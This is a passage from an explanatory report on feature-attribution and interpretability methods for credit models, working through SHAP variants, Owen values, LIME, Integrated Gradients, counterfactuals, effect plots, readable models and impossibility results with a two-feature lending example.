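where $\binom{n}{|z|}$ is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a mixture with one or nine of the applicant's values has a weight of 0.1, and a mixture with five has about 0.0014. The near-complete and near-empty sets carry the most weight because they show most clearly what a single feature does. The weight is infinite for the full applicant and the full reference, which forces the fitted model to match both predictions exactly.

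In the two-feature example, the regression must match the model's output when both features are absent and when both are present. This fixes the base value at 0.05 and the sum of the attributions at 0.35. The two mixed cases, each with only one feature present, would give 0.10 for late payments and 0.05 for card use, which is 0.20 less than the required sum. Because both cases have the same weight, the regression adds 0.10 to each attribution, which gives the Shapley values of 0.20 for late payments and 0.15 for card use.

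Lundberg and Lee proved that Kernel SHAP's regression gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every set of inputs. In practice the program samples some of the sets, and they found that this needed fewer predictions than sampling orders of the inputs for similar accuracy. Like LIME, Kernel SHAP only has to query the model. Because of the sampling, two runs can give slightly different attributions unless the analyst fixes the random seed, the number that starts the sampling.

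Tree SHAP computes exact values quickly, but only for models made of decision trees. Lundberg and colleagues noticed that many sets of features lead to the same places in a tree, so their algorithm does not have to try the sets one by one. It goes down each tree once, tracking what share of the sets of each size would reach each branch. It calculates attributions at the end points and, because the values are additive, sums the results from all the trees. For each tree, the factor of $2^n$ in the running time becomes the square of the tree's depth. With 100 features and a depth of 10, that factor falls from about $10^{30}$ to 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

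### Two versions of Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP has two versions, which can give different explanations of the same model. The interventional version replaces absent features with values from a reference group, as in the calculations above. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why this is fast. When one applicant's features are mixed with those of one reference case, the mixture reaches the end of a given route through a tree only if certain features come from the applicant and certain others from the reference case. The program can use this "and" condition to calculate each contribution directly.

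The path-dependent version needs no reference group. As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes it, the calculation follows the applicant's branch wherever a tree splits on a known feature. At a split on an absent feature, it averages the branches, weighting each by how often it occurs in the training data.

The lender could write the example model as a tree that splits first on late payments or as one that splits first on card use. The two trees give identical predictions for every applicant. If the 1,000 past applicants are both the training data and the reference group, the attributions are as follows:

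| Method | Late payments | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | 0.150 | 0.115 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on late payments first | 0.196 | 0.069 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on card use first | 0.095 | 0.170 |

All three rows add up to 0.265, but the main reason for the refusal changes in the last row, even though no applicant's score has changed. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains that interventional values depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, while path-dependent values also depend on how the trees are built. This favours interventional values for refusal notices, since the reasons given to an applicant should not depend on the order of splits in the trees. FinRegLab reports that lenders often use the interventional version with XGBoost, a popular program for building tree-based credit models. Researchers still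 disagree about how to fill in absent features when features are correlated.

An analyst can choose a version without noticing. RAPIDS, a set of data-science tools that run on graphics processors, uses the interventional version if the user supplies reference data and the path-dependent one otherwise. In SHAP's own tree explainer, the version setting defaults to "auto".

### Owen values for groups of related features

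Credit models often contain several versions of the same fact. Suppose the lender replaces the late-payment feature with two, one for bank cards and one for store cards, and the model treats an applicant as late if either is 1. Both are 1 for our applicant. The predicted risk is still 0.40, and the reference is again someone with no late payments and low card use.

With three features there are six orders. Card use now comes first in two of them, where it gets 0.05, and after at least one late-payment feature in the other four, where it gets 0.25. Its Shapley value rises from 0.15 to 0.183. The two late-payment features get 0.083 each, or 0.167 together. Because the late-payment information was recorded twice, card use now ranks above it, even when the two late-payment values are added together.

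Owen values solve this problem by keeping related features together. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) defines them as Shapley values computed only from orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively. In the example, that leaves four of the six orders, with card use either first or last. Card use goes back to 0.15, and the late-payment features get 0.10 each. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) states that, in general, the Owen values within a group add up to the Shapley value the group would have as a single feature.

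FinRegLab finds that some lenders have begun to use Owen values for similar or correlated features. But the most common practice is to compute an attribution for each feature and then add up the attributions that fall under the same reason. These sums are valid Shapley totals, but as the example shows, they can depend on how many versions of a fact the developer included. Owen values remove that dependence only if the developer groups the features sensibly. Putting late payments on store cards in a separate group, for instance, gives the ordinary Shapley values again. The developer therefore needs to document why they chose the groups, as they do for the reference group.

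### LIME

LIME does not try to divide up a difference from a reference. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out its procedure:

1. Perturb the case by making many altered copies of it, each with some of its features changed or removed.
2. Query the complex model for its prediction on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
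4. Select a small number of features, so that a person can read the result.
5. Fit a weighted linear model to the predictions, using only those features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The simplest version of the example uses only the applicant and the two cases that differ from the applicant in one feature. The applicant's risk is 0.40, compared with 0.10 for the case without late payments and 0.15 for the case without high card use. A linear model fits all three cases exactly, with a coefficient of 0.30 for late payments and 0.25 for high card use.

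These coefficients add up to 0.55, although the applicant's risk is only 0.35 higher than that of someone with neither problem. Each coefficient includes the whole joint effect of 0.20, because removing either feature removes that effect. The coefficients correctly measure how much the risk would change if one feature changed, but they are wrong as shares of the applicant's risk, and labeling them "contributions" in a file would mislead a reader.

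The example also shows why a good fit can be misleading. The linear model matches all three cases perfectly, but it predicts an impossible risk of −0.15 for someone with neither problem. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the explanation fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. This estimate is useful, but it covers only the copies used to calculate it.

LIME's coefficients also depend on the kernel width. If we add the fourth case, someone with neither problem, and use straight-line distance, a width of 0.5 gives coefficients of about 0.30 and 0.25. With a width of 1 they fall to 0.25 and 0.20, and with a very large width they approach 0.20 and 0.15. The last pair matches the Shapley values, but only because there are two features and LIME now gives all four cases nearly equal weight. Lundberg and Lee criticized LIME because its users choose the weights by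 rule of thumb. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression, with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

FinRegLab notes that LIME's explanations are relatively sensitive to the weighting and can also change substantially with the number of samples. Lenders use LIME less than they once did, sometimes only as a baseline for judging other tools. LIME's speed is seldom a problem for credit models. Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies.

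LIME is more convincing as a way to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the messages held back for testing correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages. Of the messages containing that word, 99% were about atheism. A validator can reject such a model without exact shares if a word unrelated to the subject appears near the top of the list. The validator can then confirm the fault by removing the word and running the model again.

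### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, which plays the same role as SHAP's reference, and moves to the applicant in a straight line. At each point on the way it measures the gradient, meaning how steeply the prediction rises as each input rises. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution for input $i$ as

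$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the model, $x$ is the applicant and $x'$ is the baseline. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. The fraction inside the integral is the gradient for input $i$, and the integral averages it over the path. Multiplying this average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the change in the input, converts it into a change in the prediction.

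The baseline is someone who has neither problem, so both features equal $\alpha$ along the path. The gradient for late payments is $0.10 + 0.20\alpha$, which averages 0.20. The gradient for card use is $0.05 + 0.20\alpha$, which averages 0.15. Both inputs change by 1, so the attributions are 0.20 and 0.15, the same as the Shapley values.

The two methods' results match here because the joint effect is a simple product, but they do not match for every model. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, where both baselines are zero and the inputs to explain are 1 and 3. On the straight path from the baseline, the first input is always the smaller one, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. Shapley values give each input one half, because neither can raise the output while the other stays at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues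 consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

Integrated Gradients uses a path from the baseline because the gradient at the applicant's own position can be zero even for an input that raised the score. Suppose a model's risk score rises with the number of missed payments and then levels off. For someone on the level part, one more or one fewer missed payment makes no difference, so the gradient there is zero and missed payments seem irrelevant. The path from the baseline passes through the part where the score was rising, so Integrated Gradients attributes part of the prediction to missed payments.

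Integrated Gradients suits neural networks because their predictions usually change smoothly and standard software can compute the gradients for all inputs in one operation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the path are usually enough, although a highly nonlinear translation network needed up to 1,000. A single Shapley order, by contrast, takes one prediction per input, or 10,000 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. According to FinRegLab, lenders with neural networks tend to choose Integrated Gradients. The basic method doesn't work for decision trees because their predictions change in jumps, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.

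A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. In the example, taking the gradient at the end of each of ten steps gives 0.21 and 0.16. These total 0.37, which is nearly 6% too high. With twenty steps, the total falls to 0.36, within 3% of the correct value. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with the actual difference in predictions and adding steps if the two are too far apart.

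Choosing a baseline is harder in lending than in image recognition, where an all-black image is a natural choice. An applicant with zero in every field would have no income and an age of zero, and nobody can say what a neutral prediction for such a person would be. For refusal notices, FinRegLab describes a better approach, drawing many baselines from the approved applicants and averaging the results. The path from baseline to applicant can still pass through unrealistic cases. Halfway along the path in our example, the late-payment flag is 0.5, a value that no real applicant has and that was absent from the training data.

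Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Other researchers later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of properties, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a defined class of methods. These results give the formula a sound mathematical basis, but a lender still has to justify its choice of baseline.

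### The settings to record

Someone who wants to reproduce an attribution needs the model, the applicant's data and every setting that can change the result. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that also covers quality tests and known weaknesses. The table below lists only what a second analyst needs to get the same numbers, and shows what each item can change in the two-feature example.

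| What to record | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| Model version and the scale of its output | Late payments get 0.20 on the probability scale and 1.50 on the log-odds scale |
| Definitions of the features, and any groups | Splitting late payments into two features puts card use first |
| The reference group or baseline, with the actual rows | Late payments get anything from 0 to 0.30 |
| Method and version, such as interventional Tree SHAP | Late payments get between 0.095 and 0.196 |
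| For sampling methods, the number of samples and the random seed | Attributions can vary from run to run |
| For Integrated Gradients, the path and the number of steps | The total is 0.37 with ten steps and 0.36 with twenty, instead of 0.35 |
| For LIME, how it alters the copies, the distance measure, the kernel width and the number of features kept | Late payments get between 0.20 and 0.30 |
| Name and version of the software | A later release may correct an error or change a default |

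The output scale is easy to overlook. SHAP's tree explainer works on the model's "raw" output by default, which for many credit models is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. On that scale the applicant's attributions are 1.50 and 1.04, which would be impossible as probabilities because they exceed 1.

Some software saves part of this information automatically. Seldon's Alibi stores the Tree SHAP version, the output scale and the average reference prediction with each explanation, but the analyst still has to keep the reference rows. Sarpong and Commey illustrate their checklist with a credit model that has 14 features and a reference group of 1,000 cases from the training data. They describe the calculation as exact, with no sampling error, which is true for those 1,000 cases, but a different draw would give slightly different attributions.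 In our example, the attribution for late payments would typically move by about 0.003 between draws of 1,000 cases and by about 0.01 between draws of 100. RAPIDS suggests starting with between 100 and 1,000 cases, and a lender whose fourth and fifth reasons are nearly tied has cause to use 1,000.

A validator can quickly check SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions by adding them to the reference prediction. The result should equal the applicant's prediction on the same scale. This check catches mismatched scales or too few steps along the path. It does not show which version of Tree SHAP the analyst used, because all the versions in the example, including the one that puts card use first, add up to 0.265.

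## Counterfactuals, effect plots and directly interpretable models

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed a decision. A refused applicant may care more about this than about attributions, which divide up a score among the inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

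### Counterfactuals as an optimisation problem

To find a counterfactual, a program solves

$$\min_{x' \in A(x)} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le t$$

Here $x$ is the applicant, $x'$ is an altered version of the applicant, and $f(x')$ is the predicted risk for that version. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above the threshold $t$. The set $A(x)$ contains the altered versions that the developer considers feasible, and $d$ measures the size of the change from $x$ to $x'$.

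Suppose the lender in the two-feature example has lowered its threshold from 0.15 to 0.12. The applicant with late payments and high card use has a risk of 0.40. Removing the late payments lowers the risk to 0.10, which is below the threshold, but removing the high card use lowers it only to 0.15. The counterfactual explanation is therefore that the lender would have approved the same application without the late payments.

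The attributions, however, assign high card use 0.15 of the 0.35 difference in risk between the applicant and someone with neither problem, so a notice based on them might list card use as the second reason. But at a threshold of 0.12, card use never affects the decision, because the lender refuses everyone with late payments and approves everyone without them. A policy that requires accurate reasons should specify whether those reasons must explain the score or the decision.

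A validator can easily check that a counterfactual is valid by running the altered application through the model. Checking that no smaller change would have worked is harder, because the validator has to search the alternatives.

### Why a valid counterfactual may not help the applicant

An unrestricted search can return changes that nobody can make, such as a lower age. The developer excludes these by limiting $A(x)$. For example, date of birth stays fixed, the age of an account can only rise, and total debt has to fall when a card balance does. Late payments are a harder case because the applicant can't erase them, but they may eventually drop out of the period the model covers. If the developer allows only changes that the applicant can make today, card use is the only feature left. Changing it alone leaves the risk above the threshold, so the search finds no counterfactual.

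The right limits on a counterfactual search depend on whether it is meant to explain a refusal or advise the applicant. The late payments are a true reason for the refusal, but they are useless as advice on getting a loan this month because the applicant can't undo them. A lender that uses one search for both purposes will either omit real reasons or give impossible advice.

Several counterfactuals can also be equally valid. At the old threshold of 0.15, either of the two single-feature changes would have led to approval. When the features are amounts, the counterfactual that the search returns depends on how $d$ compares them. Suppose another applicant could cross the threshold by earning £6,000 more or owing £4,000 less. If $d$ measures changes in pounds, the search returns the debt change because it is smaller. If $d$ divides each change by the feature's typical variation, say £20,000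 for income and £5,000 for debt, the income change is 0.3 and the debt change is 0.8, so the search returns the income change. A lender can avoid choosing arbitrarily by showing several counterfactuals, which also makes it harder to leave out a reason the lender would rather not mention.

A counterfactual assumes that the model, the threshold and all the other inputs stay the same, so even a feasible one does not guarantee a loan. FinRegLab notes that lenders may adjust their minimum scores when economic conditions change, and may combine the score with fixed rules and human judgement. The applicant may also change another input, for instance by using up savings to pay off a card. The model has learned only that people with low card use default less often, so a counterfactual does not show that paying off a card makes anyone less likely to default. A careful notice describes only the past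 decision, for example "we would have approved this application without the late payments".

### Effect plots

The sample clause requires a validator to confirm that each effect runs in the direction a lending expert would expect. For this the validator needs to see how the prediction changes over a feature's whole range. A partial dependence plot shows it as a single average line. For each value $v$ of feature $j$, the program gives every applicant in the dataset that value, leaves their other features alone and averages the predictions:

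$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(v,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of applicants, and $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for all of applicant $i$'s features except $j$.

The lender's 1,000 past applicants include 700 with low card use and 300 with high card use. Their average risk would be 0.065 if none of them had late payments and 0.225 if all of them did, so the line rises by 0.16. For a feature with many values, the validator looks at the slope and at any jumps or flat stretches. In an example from FinRegLab, risk rises gradually with the debt-to-income ratio up to a certain point, then much faster.

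An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws a separate line for each applicant instead of averaging them. In the example, 700 lines rise by 0.10 and 300 rise by 0.30, so no applicant has the average effect of 0.16. If late payments had the same effect for everyone, the lines would be parallel. Here the slopes differ because the effect depends on card use.

Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Suppose that opening a new card raises the predicted risk by 0.08 for applicants with short credit histories and lowers it by 0.08 for those with long ones. If each group makes up half the dataset, the partial dependence line is flat, and a validator may conclude that the model ignores new cards. The ICE plot shows half the lines rising and half falling. A partial dependence line that slopes the right way is weak evidence that an effect is sensible for everyone, and recording the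 share of ICE lines that slope the wrong way gives better evidence. Thousands of lines make an ICE plot hard to read, but plotting only a sample or colouring the lines by a second feature helps.

Both plots can also include predictions for people who could not exist. FinRegLab describes a model whose features include the numbers of past loans and past defaults. To plot the effect of three defaults, the program assigns three defaults to everyone, including people who have only ever had one loan. The training data included no such people, so the model's predictions for them mean little.

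Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots reduce this problem by making only small changes. The program divides the feature's range into intervals. For each interval, it takes only the applicants whose own value lies there and calculates how much their predictions change, on average, between the lower and upper ends. It then adds up the changes from left to right:

$$\text{ALE}_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in N_k} \Bigl[ f\bigl(z_k,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr) - f\bigl(z_{k-1},\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr) \Bigr] - c$$

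Interval $k$ runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ and contains the $n_k$ applicants in the set $N_k$. The interval that contains $v$ is $k(v)$, and the constant $c$ shifts the line so that its average is zero.

For the step from two defaults to three, the program uses only people with three defaults. They have all had at least three loans, so each of them could have had either two or three defaults. But each step uses fewer cases, and FinRegLab notes that ALE plots need more data. ALE plots still show averages, so opposite effects within an interval cancel out. If the ALE and partial dependence lines for a feature differ clearly, the usual cause is correlation with other features, and the ALE line is safer to rely on.

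### Permutation importance

Effect plots show how predictions change with a feature's value, but not whether the feature makes them more accurate. Permutation importance measures this by shuffling one feature's values among the applicants and recording how much worse the predictions become. Unlike the methods above, it requires knowing which applicants defaulted.

Suppose the predicted risks in the two-feature example match the actual default rates. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome is 0.098. Shuffling late payments increases this error by 0.018, and shuffling card use by 0.011. The model's accuracy therefore depends more on late payments than on card use.

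These figures describe accuracy over 1,000 people. Unlike attributions for a single case, they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered a score, and they don't add up to anyone's score. Like any global ranking, they can't explain why a particular person was refused.

Permutation importance on recent loans is calculated from actual repayments, so it falls when a feature becomes a weaker predictor of default. Attributions can miss this change. However, the lender has to wait for the loans to run long enough and has no repayment data for refused applicants.

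Duplicate features distort the ranking. Suppose the lender again splits late payments into one feature for bank cards and one for store cards, and the two always agree. Shuffling one increases the error by only 0.0045, because the model can still use the other to identify everyone who paid late. Both features therefore rank below card use, although late payments matter as much as before. Shuffling them together increases the error by the full 0.018, so a developer who files a list of the ten most important features should shuffle related features as a group.

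### Models that people can read

A developer can choose a model that people can read directly, instead of using the methods described so far to examine a finished model from the outside. In a small decision tree, the explanation is the path an applicant takes through the splits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes, so a tree soon becomes too large for people to understand.

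A scorecard gives points for each answer and adds them up. The two-feature credit model is a scorecard in which late payments score 2 points, high card use scores 1, and having both adds another 4. Each point adds 0.05 to a starting risk of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.12, the lender refuses anyone with more than one point.

A generalised additive model replaces the points with a curve for each feature:

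$$g(\text{risk}) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a starting value, each $f$ is a curve learned from the data, and $g$ usually converts the risk to log-odds. Each curve is the feature's entire effect on that scale, so it cannot mask opposite effects. The drawback is that the model has no term for joint effects.

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) in the InterpretML toolkit adds tables for selected pairs of features to its single-feature curves. It can show the joint effect of late payments and card use as a separate entry, whereas Shapley values split that effect between the two features. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, explains that the EBM picks the pairs that most reduce the error left over from the single-feature curves. It may therefore leave out a pair of features that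 matter only in combination.

Readable models can be long. On 24 real datasets, Krishnamoorthy's EBMs averaged 2,278 table entries, more than the 1,674 end points in XGBoost's trees. RuleFit, which produces a weighted list of rules, needed 133 terms. An EBM is still easier to check than XGBoost because its entries form curves that a validator can inspect one by one, but a validator with sixty curves to inspect can miss an odd one.

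Monotonicity constraints make a model more sensible but not necessarily readable. A model with a thousand trees is still hard to read, even if its predicted risk can only rise with late payments. According to FinRegLab, most lenders combine structural constraints with post hoc tools, and models described as "inherently interpretable" can still involve complex mathematics that needs careful validation.

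With a readable model, people can see where a disparity comes from and edit the model to reduce it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an EBM to identify people who had had a heart attack. At a single threshold, it detected 89.0% of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of about 4 percentage points, because other features carried some of the same information. Also giving each sex its own starting value cut the gap to about 1 point. Separate thresholds for men and women worked equally well with XGBoost, so reducing the gap did not require a readable model, but the EBM showed which features were involved. A US lender could not use either fix, because fair lending law generally prohibits considering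 sex in credit decisions.

### Rudin's argument and the reply

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black-box models used for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be as complex as the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in places, and the person affected can't tell where. A directly interpretable model is its own explanation. Rudin also denied that using one usually reduces accuracy. Many models often predict about equally well on the same tabular data, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

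The point about errors applies best to methods that approximate the model, such as LIME. Exact Shapley values answer a narrow question correctly, but they leave things out. Attributions of 0.20 and 0.15, for example, do not show that more than half of the applicant's extra risk comes from the combination of the two features. FinRegLab observes that simple models also hide choices. A developer with four similar measures of a customer's credit limits may keep two for a logistic regression, and seldom documents what the others would have added.

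The main reply to Rudin is that complex models can predict more accurately. In lending, accuracy affects applicants as well as profits, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid and approves more who will default. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much more accurate the complex model is.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

A developer who compares a black box only with a single decision tree will exaggerate the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model, because some readable models predict better than single trees. In *XNNTab* (2025), single trees did worse than XGBoost on all seven datasets, by 0.015 to 0.19 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 directly interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The EBM performed best, by a clear margin at predicting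 amounts and a slight one at sorting cases into two classes.

Krishnamoorthy compared EBMs with complex models, as did Bin Tareaf and colleagues. Both studies used the AUC, which for a credit model is the chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the October 2026 leaderboard of TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets and 99 methods. TabArena uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times out of eleven.

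| Comparison | Best complex model | Best boosted trees | EBM | Linear or logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthy, 24 datasets (AUC) | 0.9094 (LightGBM) | 0.9094 (LightGBM) | 0.9080 | Not tested |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues, 442,067 people (AUC) | 0.8440 (TabICL) | 0.8439 (CatBoost) | 0.8430 | 0.8405 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 51 datasets (Elo) | 1,957 (Kumo-Tabular) | 1,411 (LightGBM) | 1,254 | 988 |

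The first two rows support Rudin. Krishnamoorthy's difference of 0.0014 means that LightGBM ranks about 14 more pairs correctly in every 10,000. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a margin of 0.005 before their test, and the EBM scored within that margin of every other model. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two features that reflected an existing heart diagnosis lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly ten times the spread between the models.

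TabArena supports the reply. LightGBM's lead of 156 Elo points means it should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets. Elo counts wins but not their margins, so small, consistent differences can produce a large lead. However, the newest models also have an advantage in the size of their errors. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error 20.6% lower than the EBM's and 17.1% lower than LightGBM's, but only 4.4% lower than Kumo-Tabular's.

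Kumo-Tabular and TabICL are tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. They predict new cases from labelled examples without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on the company's own model of this kind, states that tabular foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. Ordinary neural networks, when tuned, still did best on large datasets and when the test cases came from a later period than the training data. Lenders face this time gap constantly because they use past loans to judge new applicants.

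Credit data show the same trend. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), Baesens, Goethals and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. Two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, did best on average, and their advantage was largest when data or defaults were scarce. These models are also hard to explain. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that understanding of how they compute their predictions is still very limited.

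Rudin's claim therefore holds for only some datasets, and a developer has to test whether it holds for a particular lender's data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends a complex model only if the gain is significant and relevant. With hundreds of thousands of loans, even a trivial gain can be statistically significant. A policy that requires a comparison with a readable model should therefore set, before anyone runs the test, the smallest gain that would justify a black box. The developer then has to beat a tuned EBM by that margin on applications made after the training period.

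## What mathematical results say an explanation can establish

A developer whose black-box model beats the best readable one by the required margin still has to show how the model works, usually with SHAP. Vadrevu argues that the Shapley properties match what supervisors expect of bank capital models. Vadrevu's list includes the assurances about completeness and larger shocks, and protection against "phantom contributions", meaning credit for inputs that played no part.

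The Shapley properties can't show whether an explanation ranks contributions correctly, as one of Vadrevu's own results illustrates. In a war scenario, the largest contribution to the capital figure came from a European share index that fell by 40%, although Hong Kong's index fell by 45%. Vadrevu counts this as confirmation that the explanation is faithful, but also advises risk managers to review any scenario in which the ranking of contributions doesn't match the size of the shocks. The ranking may be right, since a shock's effect also depends on how much the portfolio holds in each market.

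The properties govern only how to divide up $v$, the function that gives a prediction for each set of known features. They do not specify how to define $v$ or what a reader may infer from the result.

### Correlated features

Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown features from the reference group without regard to the known ones, which breaks any correlation between the two. The conditional version uses only cases that share the known features, which preserves the correlation. (Some researchers call the interventional version "marginal", as in the full title of *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024).)

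Suppose the lender's model uses only late payments, with a risk of 0.35 for applicants who have them and 0.05 for everyone else. Card use is in the data, but the model ignores it. Of the 1,000 past applicants, 300 had late payments, so the average risk is 0.14. Of the 300 with high card use, 200 also had late payments, so their average risk is 0.25. For an applicant with both problems, the two versions define $v$ as follows:

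| Known about the applicant | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| High card use | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Late payments | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The interventional version attributes the whole difference of 0.21 to late payments and none to card use. In the conditional version, card use adds 0.11 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.055, and late payments get the other 0.155. A feature the model never uses therefore gets about a quarter of the total. This doesn't violate the dummy property, because card use does change the conditional $v$. But it is the kind of phantom contribution that Vadrevu wants to exclude, so that assurance depends on using the interventional version.

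Like partial dependence plots, the interventional version has the weakness of querying the model about people who could not exist. Suppose another model has one feature for late payments in the past 6 months and one for the past 12. Anyone with the first must also have the second. The predicted risk is 0.05 for someone with neither, 0.15 for someone who paid late only 7 to 12 months ago, and 0.40 for someone who paid late in the past 6 months.

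To compare the last person with the first, interventional SHAP needs a prediction for an impossible applicant, one who paid late in the past 6 months but not in the past 12. The model will return a number, but no training case constrains it. If the number is 0.05, SHAP attributes 0.125 to the 6-month feature and 0.225 to the 12-month feature. If it is 0.40, the attributions are 0.30 and 0.05. Two models that make the same predictions for every possible applicant can therefore be given different main reasons for the same refusal.

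The choice of version should depend on the compliance claim. Interventional values are better evidence of whether the model uses a forbidden feature, as long as that feature varies in the reference group. Conditional values are more useful when searching for stand-ins, because a feature that is not a model input gets a non-zero value when the inputs carry information about it. Neither version fixes the problem in the 6-month example, but the developer can fix it by replacing the two features with one that records when the applicant last paid late.

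### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Correlation between features also limits what a list of top features can establish. Suppose late payments on bank cards and on store cards always occur together. One training run may produce a model that uses only the bank-card feature, and the next may produce one that uses only the store-card feature. The two models make identical predictions for real applicants, but interventional attributions rank a different feature first for each.

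*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turns this into a theorem, with a proof verified by the proof checker Lean. It applies wherever equally acceptable models can rank two features in opposite orders, as correlation allows. No ranking can then meet three conditions at once:

- It agrees with the attributions of each model.
- It stays the same from one model to the next.
- It puts every pair of features in order.

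The proof is that if one model ranks bank cards first and another ranks store cards first, a ranking that matches each model has to change between them. Dropping the third condition and accepting ties removes the conflict. Averaging the attributions over many such models produces a tie between interchangeable features.

The sample clause calls for the ten features with the largest average effect. A lender that retrains its model every quarter may therefore have to explain changes in the list even when the model treats applicants the same way as before. The policy could let developers report correlated features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this by showing that a single group of correlated features can make attributions to individual features fail, even for very simple functions, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed.

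### Whether an attribution shows what the model would do next

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using a feature's attribution to infer how changing that feature would change the model's prediction is sometimes no better than guessing. A validator who sees a positive attribution for debt therefore cannot conclude from that alone that more debt would raise the predicted risk.

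The problem is visible with one feature. Suppose everyone in the reference group has a debt-to-income ratio of 20%, and the applicant's is 40%. Two models make these predictions:

| Debt-to-income ratio | 20% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that keeps rising | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Model that peaks early | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In both models, the applicant's debt gets an attribution of 0.20, the difference between 0.30 and 0.10. Yet slightly more debt would raise the predicted risk in the first model and lower it in the second. The attribution depends on the predictions at 20% and 40%, which give no information about the slope at 40%.

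The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies efficiency and, for a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, makes each attribution depend only on that feature's own effect. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. The theorem also assumes that the reference group includes values outside the range the validator is asking about, which is nearly always true. Finally, it assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

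Suppose the validator has to decide from the attribution alone whether the risk rises or falls near the applicant. Specificity is the chance of correctly recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising a falling one. Whatever rule the validator adopts, the levels that hold for every model of this type satisfy

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

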